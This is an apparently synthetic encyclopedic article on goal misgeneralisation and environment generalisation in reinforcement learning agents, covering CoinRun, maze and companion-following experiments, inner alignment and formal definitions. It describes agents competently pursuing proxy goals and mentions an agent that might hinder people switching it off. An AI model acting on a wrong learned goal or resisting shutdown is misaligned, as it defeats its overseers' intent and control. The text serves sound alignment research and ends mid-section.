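# Goal generalisation and environment generalisation in trained agents

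## What it means for an agent to meet a new world or a new goal

A trained agent is a program that has learned from experience how to choose actions. Environment generalisation is its ability to stay competent in environments that differ from those it was trained in. Goal generalisation is its ability to pursue the right goal outside training, whether that is the goal its designers intended or a new one given by a user. Researchers study both because nearly every agent encounters situations that its training left out, and because an agent can have one ability without the other.

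A delivery robot might learn to carry parcels from the loading bay to the reception desk in a set of office buildings. If its owners then move it to a hospital, where the layout is different and the floors are more slippery, it has to do the same job in a new environment. If a nurse asks it to fetch a wheelchair once it knows the hospital well, it faces a new goal in a familiar environment, because it never fetched wheelchairs in training. Engineers have begun to test how real robots handle similar changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) evaluates models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, with separate tests for changes in what the robot sees, in the language of its instructions, and in its states and actions.

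### The formal parts of the problem

Much of the research on these questions uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it has five parts:

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

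S is the set of states, or possible situations. A state specifies where the robot stands, what it carries and which doors are open. A is the set of actions, such as turning the wheels or closing the gripper. T is the transition function, which describes the dynamics. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each step, such as 1 when a parcel lands on the reception desk and 0 otherwise. Finally, p gives the probability of each starting state.

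The agent's policy, π(a | s), is its learned rule for choosing actions: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. An agent that sees only part of the state, like a robot with a camera, has to work from its observations instead. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in a run:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]

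Often a discount makes later rewards count for less.

A single MDP describes one building and one errand. To cover many buildings and errands, Kirk and colleagues use a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs that share some features and differ in others. A context picks out one member of the family and stays fixed for the length of a run. Contexts can differ in their starting states (including how things are laid out), dynamics, observations or reward function. In a video game, the context might be the random number that generates a level. For the robot, it would be the floor plan, the floor surface, the lighting and the errand. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, with no further training in between. The difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called a distribution shift.

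A new building and a new errand therefore change different parts of the MDP. Wet floors change the transition function T but not the reward function R, while replacing the parcel with a wheelchair changes R but not T. In Kirk and colleagues' examples, moving a robot from a simulator to the real world changes the dynamics and the observations but probably not the reward, while giving a self-driving car a new destination changes the reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its definitions by dividing the MDP into an environment (states, actions and transition function) and a task (reward function, starting states, discount and time limit). The same maze can then be used for several tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors, and a task such as grasping a cup can stay the same while friction or visual textures change.

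Researchers draw the line between goal and environment in different places. Luo and colleagues treat starting states as part of the task, so a rearranged building would be a new task, although most people would call it a new environment. They also note that much of the literature uses "environment" for the whole MDP, including the reward. It is simplest to count layout, dynamics and appearance as the environment and only the reward function as the goal.

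Some methods store knowledge of the environment's dynamics separately from knowledge of the reward. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) devised a method with two components. The first predicts what the agent will encounter under a given policy, and the second holds the weights that turn those encounters into reward. When either the dynamics or the reward changes, the agent needs to relearn only the relevant component. Their experiments changed the reward but kept the dynamics fixed. In *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many later studies did the same, although many practical problems also involve different dynamics.

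Benchmarks that allow no extra practice vary the states and observations more often than the reward. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Rearranging or repainting objects in a simulator is easy, whereas varying the reward forces the designer to decide how the agent will find out what the goal is. Thirty-four of the benchmarks varied several things at once, so a drop in score on them has no single obvious cause unless the tester can hold the other factors fixed.

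### Four combinations of environment and goal

Crossing the two kinds of novelty gives four situations, each with its own standard of success.

| | Familiar goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment | The robot takes parcels to reception in a building it trained in. Success: it does as well as at the end of training. | The robot fetches a wheelchair in a building it knows. Success: it drops the old errand and uses its knowledge of the building for the new one. |
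| New environment | The robot takes parcels to reception in an unfamiliar building. Success: it gets around competently, and reception is still where it takes them. | The robot fetches a wheelchair in an unfamiliar building. Success: it copes with the building and takes up the new errand together. |

Giving an agent a familiar goal in a new environment tests more than its competence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states two conditions for safe generalisation, which are that the policy must act capably in new situations and that it must use its capabilities for the designer's intended goal. A robot delivering parcels to reception fails the first condition if it jams in a doorway and the second if it drives smoothly to the wrong desk. A tester who counts only parcels at reception would record zero in both cases and could not tell the two failures apart.

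Experiments do not always fill all four cells. *APT* (2026), a paper on robots that follow written instructions, reports 110 pick-and-place trials in four settings: objects from training, unseen objects, unseen objects with unseen containers, and unseen objects and containers in an unseen environment. The comparison model, π0.5, performed significantly worse as more of the setting became unfamiliar. Because the environment was new only when the objects and containers were also new, the trials do not show how a robot would perform a familiar task in a new environment.

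### Instructed goals and learned goals

"New goal" can mean two things. One is an instructed goal, which the agent receives as an input when someone uses it, like the nurse's request or the car's destination. An instructed goal is new if the agent never trained on it. A policy of this kind turns observations into actions and receives no reward after training, so rewriting the reward function changes how a tester scores the agent but not what the agent does. This is why, as Kirk and colleagues observe, a policy often needs some indication of the goal wherever the reward varies. An agent given a new instruction can fail by continuing to pursue its old goal, or by pursuing the new one without the skill to achieve it.

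A learned goal is the goal that an agent's behaviour serves as a result of training. The word "goal" does not imply a wish or intention here, and the goal need not be represented anywhere inside the agent. It can differ from the intended goal from the start without anyone noticing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, a reward of 1 for reaching something red would give the same scores. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the door or reliably go to the red objects, since both behaviours are consistent with its training.

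Reaching red things is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The maze with blue doors is a distinguishing level, a situation in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result as judged by the intended goal. The delivery robot could also learn a proxy goal if reception stood beside the main entrance in every building it trained in. In a hospital with reception upstairs, it might steer around the trolleys but leave each parcel by the main entrance.

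*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more realistic example, in which an agent learns to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either correctness or the label the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they make different predictions on adversarial code.

The bad outcome is usually called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Their CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines it similarly, as robust capability with respect to some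 other goal, together with very poor results by the intended one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such failures as part of a wider forecasting problem, which it calls goal generalisation. The problem is to use knowledge of how an agent's training went to predict how it will behave in environments it has not seen.

In the red-door maze, the intended goal stays the same while the environment changes, and the change reveals what the agent had learned. A new environment can therefore test an agent's goal even when the task is an old one. Both senses can also apply to the same agent. A robot that takes instructions has learned some rule for turning words into tasks, and outside the requests it received in training, that rule may differ from the one its designers intended.

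### Robustness on two axes

Researchers usually measure robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working outside training, with a single number. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the expected return in the training contexts minus the expected return in the test contexts:

GenGap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

This number is useful but has some oddities. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap also misses the distinction that matters most here, between the robot stuck in a doorway and the robot that delivers everything to the entrance. If the two did equally well in training and neither earns any reward in the hospital, they have the same gap.

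*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note from the work with Hubinger and others on learned optimisation, proposed describing robustness with two axes instead of one, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". The first is whether the agent can still achieve anything in a new situation, and the second is whether the objective it pursues there still matches the one it was selected for. An agent whose capabilities do not carry over breaks, but one that keeps its capabilities and not its objective will competently achieve something else. More robust capabilities therefore help only as far as the objective also carries over, and Mikulik suggests that for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

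The reason for that preference is that competence lets an agent bring about outcomes that would never happen by chance. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. Mikulik gives the example of an agent that might hinder people's attempts to switch it off, if it is capable enough and its abilities extend to such situations. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one participant added that as systems grow larger, capability failures might go away while alignment failures get worse.

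The arguments that an agent pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that breaks down are about what could happen, and they depend on how capable the agent is. For weak machines, the opposite can easily be true. A robot that leaves parcels at the wrong door is an inconvenience, while a clumsy one that falls down a staircase can injure people. The arguments become more plausible as agents become more capable, because a breakdown is usually visible and tends to stop the work, while an agent making steady progress towards the wrong outcome may appear to be working properly for a long time.

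Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. A commenter, William_S, suggested measuring competence by inferring the reward function that best accounts for the agent's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh agent on it, and counting the training steps the fresh agent needs to do as well as the original. Langosco and colleagues later offered a statistical test of whether an agent is acting towards any goal at all. It compares p_agt(τ), the probability of an observed run τ if the agent is pursuing some reward function, with p_dev(τ), the probability of the same run under a policy that optimises nothing in particular. If the test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. They worked out these probabilities for a gridworld, a simple world made of squares. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a plausible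 proxy goal for each agent and checked whether its behaviour fitted that goal.

Failures of competence alone are easiest to recognise when programmers write the agent's goal by hand. A participant in the *2-D Robustness* discussion gave the example of robots that search for a plan. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard and the robot may do poorly, even though its goal hasn't changed. There is no written record of a goal that emerges from training, and some researchers doubt that behaviour divides cleanly into a goal and a level of competence.

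### How this relates to inner alignment

The term "inner alignment" comes from Hubinger and colleagues, and it overlaps with goal generalisation but is not a synonym for it. They start from the possibility that a trained model itself searches through possible plans, comparing them by a criterion represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. The criterion that training uses to select the model is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

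In this strict sense, inner alignment concerns what goes on inside the model. The term does not apply to a model that runs no internal search, because such a model has no mesa-objective. The model can still misgeneralise its goal, because goal misgeneralisation is defined by behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, which is closer to a learned goal than a mesa-objective is. They warn that a behavioural objective can be trivial, since even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

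Inner alignment and goal misgeneralisation also differ in what they compare the agent with. An inner-aligned model pursues the objective its designers wrote down. If that objective is wrong, the model will still pursue it, both in training and afterwards, and the fault lies in outer alignment. The two terms also differ in timing. A mesa-objective can diverge from the base objective during training with no outward sign, whereas goal misgeneralisation occurs only when the agent meets a situation where the two objectives call for different actions and acts on the wrong one. The definition of inner alignment does not cover competence in a new building or the ability to take up a new errand. Many writers use "inner alignment" more loosely, for any case in which capabilities carry over and the objective does not, so the term may refer to a search process inside a model or only to a pattern in its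 behaviour.

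## Game-playing agents that keep their skill and lose the intended goal

The first experiments to show a trained agent keeping its skill but losing the intended goal used simple video games. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on one version of a game and tested them on a slightly altered one. They called the result an objective robustness failure. When they revised the paper for publication in 2022, with Langosco as first author, they added a formal definition and adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had suggested.

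Their three best-known games are CoinRun, a maze with cheese in the corner, and a maze of keys and chests. In each, the reward function stays the same and only the contents of the levels change, so all three are cases of a familiar goal in a new environment. The games come from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels at random. The agents see only the pixels on the screen. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. With that many levels, an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, so its skills have to work in levels it has never seen.

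### CoinRun

The earlier paper *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. In each level, a character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles between them ends the run. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this standard version and then tested it in levels where the coin could be in any reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected the coin only when the coin was in its path. A proxy goal of reaching the far right of the level explains this behaviour. In training, pursuing that goal required the same moves as collecting the coin, so the agent never lost reward by following it.

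The agent's score in the altered levels can look respectable because many coins lie in its path anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that cycled blindly through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The paper's purpose was to present a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, which raised the figure to 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate reward functions. The comparison between the ordinary agent and the blind program does not depend on that method.

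In an independent replication with a more direct control, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained CoinRun agents with a different learning algorithm and then made the coin invisible in the test levels. The agents earned nearly the same average reward as they did with a visible coin. If they had been steering towards the coin even part of the time, hiding it should have lowered their reward.

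Koch and colleagues also tested how much variety in training would prevent the failure. They trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels, then tested all of them with random coins. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, separately from objective failures, in which it missed the coin but reached the end. Objective failures became rarer as the share of random coins rose, and even 2% cut them to about a third. Capability failures became somewhat more common. A few random coins may disrupt the habit of running right without teaching the harder skill of finding a coin, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

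Varying the coin's position in every training level worked well even when the variation was small. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth, and it then collected coins placed anywhere in a level.

### What the CoinRun agent learned inside

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which is the policy that chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

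They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An actor with the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall, or come back after passing through. The critic's proxy was therefore to get to the wall, while the actor's was to move right.

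Anyone who tried to infer the agent's goal from the critic's value estimates would therefore have been wrong about what the actor does. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the correct values.

Later work suggests that the network hardly registers the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert program whenever it was uncertain. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. The agent handed over control most often after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Handing over control at random moments worked significantly better than using these measures.

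To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a second program to decide when the expert should take over. When this program received the raw screen image, it called the expert in 11.4% of the steps with a coin present and in none of the steps without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert in 6.1% of the steps with a coin and 13.4% of those without, and most of these calls came near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. In training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the agent could reach it without recognising it.

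### The corner maze

In the second game, the agent has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Koch and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random in the test. The agent ignored the cheese and navigated to the upper right corner, so its proxy goal was to reach that corner. They suspected that agents in both games learned to rely on position rather than appearance because moving as far right as possible is a simple rule for choosing actions. When they trained an agent on a randomly placed yellow gem, which ruled out any proxy based on position, the agent followed one of the gem's visual features instead.

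A closer study of a related network complicates the account of the corner maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner fork, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model given only three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. When the cheese was close, the network was more likely to go to it.

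Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 grids of internal values about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these values with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single value was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze.

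Unlike the CoinRun agent, this network represents the object its designers intended it to reach. The difference in training may explain this, since an agent that meets cheese in any of 25 squares has to locate it to finish the maze. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several context-dependent goals, which fits the evidence better than saying it learned to go to the corner.

Mini and colleagues' results partly answer an objection that applies to all these experiments. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, pointed out that researchers could observe only a system's behaviour and so could not know what goal it had learned, if any. In one small network, Mini and colleagues found an internal record of the target and showed that changing it redirects the agent, which behaviour alone could not have established. They also found signs of other mechanisms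 that they had not identified.

### Keys and chests

The third game is a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Koch and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Each key opens one chest, so the number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key the agent collects lets it open one more chest. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the agent can still open only three chests, so half of the keys are useless. An agent pursuing the intended goal would collect three keys, open the three chests and ignore the remaining keys.

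The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent is carrying. Koch and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Unlike the proxies in the other two games, this one was an imperfect substitute for the reward even in training. The agent needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce enough in training that it could do well by concentrating on them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it comes across keys more often than it earns a reward. The failure is also milder, because the agent still opens chests and mainly loses time.

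### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues took their statistical test for goal-directed behaviour from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper compares two explanations of what a system does, one treating it as an agent trying to achieve some goal and the other as a device that responds to each input according to a fixed rule.

Whether a mechanical or a goal-based explanation works better depends on the system. The path of a falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A mechanical description of a network that plays Go well would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

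The test's two probabilities for a run τ, one for each kind of explanation, are weighted sums:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p(τ | d)

The first sum covers every reward function R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second covers every fixed rule d that a device might follow. The weights η say how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the run. The term p(τ | R) is the probability of the run if the agent usually chooses the best action for R and occasionally makes a mistake, and p(τ | d) allows for mistakes in the same way. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

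P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The definition of goal misgeneralisation pairs this comparison with a low test reward.

Langosco and colleagues checked the formula in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible goal was to reach one of the accessible squares. A device could respond only to the type of square directly in front of it, so it could not head for a distant square. They produced four kinds of run. In the table, a lower value of −log p means the explanation fits better.

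| Kind of run | What happens | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | The goal is in its usual place, and the program takes the shortest path to it. | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal has moved, but the program takes the shortest path to the old place. | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Failure of capability | The program starts in a new place and moves at random unless it comes across a path it has memorised. | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
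| Robust behaviour | The goal has moved, and the program takes the shortest path to the new place. | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly identifies the capability failure. It gives the same result for robust behaviour and goal misgeneralisation, so the definition also needs the test reward to tell them apart. The check is modest because the researchers wrote the rules that produced each run and did not use trained networks. They acknowledge that sensible weights for all possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

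*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also raises the more basic objection that agents and non-agents may not be distinguishable in this way even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge. This hardly matters for the gridworld, where any reasonable observer would say that a program heading straight for one square from every starting point has a target. It could matter a great deal for a system whose possible goals nobody can list.

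Shah and colleagues proposed a different definition, which applies to any learning system and does not require a reward function. It has three conditions for the test situation:

- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal there.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The paper provisionally defines a system as capable of a task if a change of prompt, or a small amount of further training relative to learning the task from scratch, would make it perform the task well.

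The two definitions differ on an agent that heads for the wrong place and could not have reached the right one. Suppose the delivery robot leaves its parcels by the main entrance of a hospital whose reception is upstairs. The only way up is a lift, and the robot has never learned to use lift buttons. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot earns no reward and plainly heads for a target. It is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, unless a little extra training would teach the robot to use the lift. If the hospital had a ramp that the robot could already climb, this would be goal misgeneralisation under both definitions.

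Shah and colleagues' extra condition is useful for deciding what to fix. Correcting the robot's goal would not get parcels upstairs if the robot could not use the lift. The condition is less useful for judging danger, because the parcels end up in the wrong place either way. It is also harder to check, since someone has to retrain the system and decide how much training counts as a little. For example, Shah and colleagues include CoinRun among their examples, but if the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, as Trinh and colleagues found, it is unclear how quickly the agent could learn to collect one.

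Hadshar noted a related problem outside games, where a wrong goal often looks like a lack of ability. In one case, a program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to label an image malignant if the image contained a ruler. On more varied images, such a program makes bad diagnoses, and it is partly a matter of description whether it has learned the wrong goal of detecting rulers or is just bad at detecting cancer.

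### The agent that followed its companion

Koch and colleagues designed their games to produce the failure, but a later example arose by accident in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that learns a task by watching a more expert player and remembers what it saw after the expert leaves. The agent's environment generalisation was good. It coped with new arrangements of objects, changes to the structure of the game and different behaviour by the expert, and it could even learn from a human player.

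The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a random order that it does not know at the start. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, the world sometimes contains a companion that visits the spheres in the correct order and may disappear partway through. The agent is also trained to predict the companion's position, but it never earns reward for following the companion.

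Shah and colleagues replaced the companion with one that always went to a wrong sphere next, and kept it in the world for the whole run. The agent followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles while losing more and more reward. Over 100 test worlds, it did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included its past reward, so evidence that it was going wrong was available throughout.

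The same agent can also fail through incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place. An agent that gets stuck earns roughly nothing, whereas this one kept collecting penalties when it followed the misleading companion. This is direct, small-scale evidence that competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than breaking down.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the agent followed the companion because doing so had earned it reward. The companion in training was always right, so "follow the companion" and "visit the spheres in the right order" required the same actions as long as it was present. The example fits Shah and colleagues' own definition less clearly, because the only abilities they list for the agent are moving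 through the world and imitating another player, which leaves open whether it could have worked out the right order alone.

### When the failure can occur

Koch and colleagues identified two conditions that training must meet before an agent can misgeneralise its goal. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and breaks down in a new environment. Second, a proxy must closely track the reward throughout training. The misgeneralisation then appears when the agent meets a level where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions.

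Diversity therefore seems to both cause the problem and cure it, depending on what varies. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in their platforms, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to get through almost any level, but the coin was always at the end. Another million levels of the same kind would have improved the agent's skill without training it to go to the coin rather than the wall.

A few training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough to prevent the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the corner maze and the keys and chests as simple gridworlds and varied the share of such levels. With ordinary training, the failure persisted in both games until that share reached about 10%, whereas 2% had made a large difference in CoinRun. In a third maze, where the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese,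 1% was enough. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses reward only in the levels that separate the goals, so when they are rare, training does little to change it. Choosing training levels adversarially, to expose the agent's worst results, gives these rare levels more weight.

An agent's own success can take it into situations that its training hardly covered. In a gridworld built by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. Agents trained in 25-step runs almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step test runs, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step runs had experienced the period after the monsters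 were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step runs.

When both conditions hold, the failure is possible, but an agent could still learn the intended goal. Koch and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy instead more often if it is simpler than the true reward, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict from what the agent sees. They offered these as plausible factors and did not measure them separately.

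These early results also give little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately designed many of their examples to show it. Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found only demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and no real-world harm. Hadshar left open whether the problem would never affect AI systems to a harmful degree or would do so only once they became more goal-directed.

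## Which feature of its target an agent learns to pursue

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, as in CoinRun, the reward does not determine which one it learns. A discussion post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), suggested that agents tend to learn the simplest one. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and leaves the others free to vary. More parameter settings therefore produce that goal, so training is more likely to reach one of them.

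A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Another post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, uses "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If that sensitivity is high, early training can strongly influence how the model turns out. Mazes with coloured shapes are good for examining both ideas because the experimenter controls every feature of the target.

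### A yellow gem or a red line

In one version of their maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not learn to find it by position. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line but no yellow line. In a sample of 102 runs, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, but a success if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

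*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with the test that seemed to show the agent had learned colour and ignored shape. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line in about half of them and the gem in only about 20%. The agent therefore probably had no red line to choose in many of the test mazes.

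They built a simpler maze that removed this difference and cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 all learned to reach a yellow line. These agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most of them still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others kept choosing the gem.

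Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this split to the way computers store colour images, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid. A green line looks the same in the green grid as the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to it. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the yellow gem but not the green line. One agent therefore seems to prefer shape and the other colour, but they actually differ in which grid they happened to use in training.

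To test this account, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in whether agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The choice of colour grid therefore explains much but not all of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

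The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem, which remains unexplained.

The random seed also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single agent can therefore mislead us about what its training procedure usually produces.

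### What agents choose after one or two stages of training

The yellow-line agents had the same target throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young studied what happens when the target changes partway through. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching the target and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 target objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

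Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. The main analysis used all 108.

In the test, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 runs with each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. These 108 agents never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

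To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "Neither object" is also an option, with its score fixed at zero. These scores cannot describe an agent whose preferences form a cycle, such as one that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

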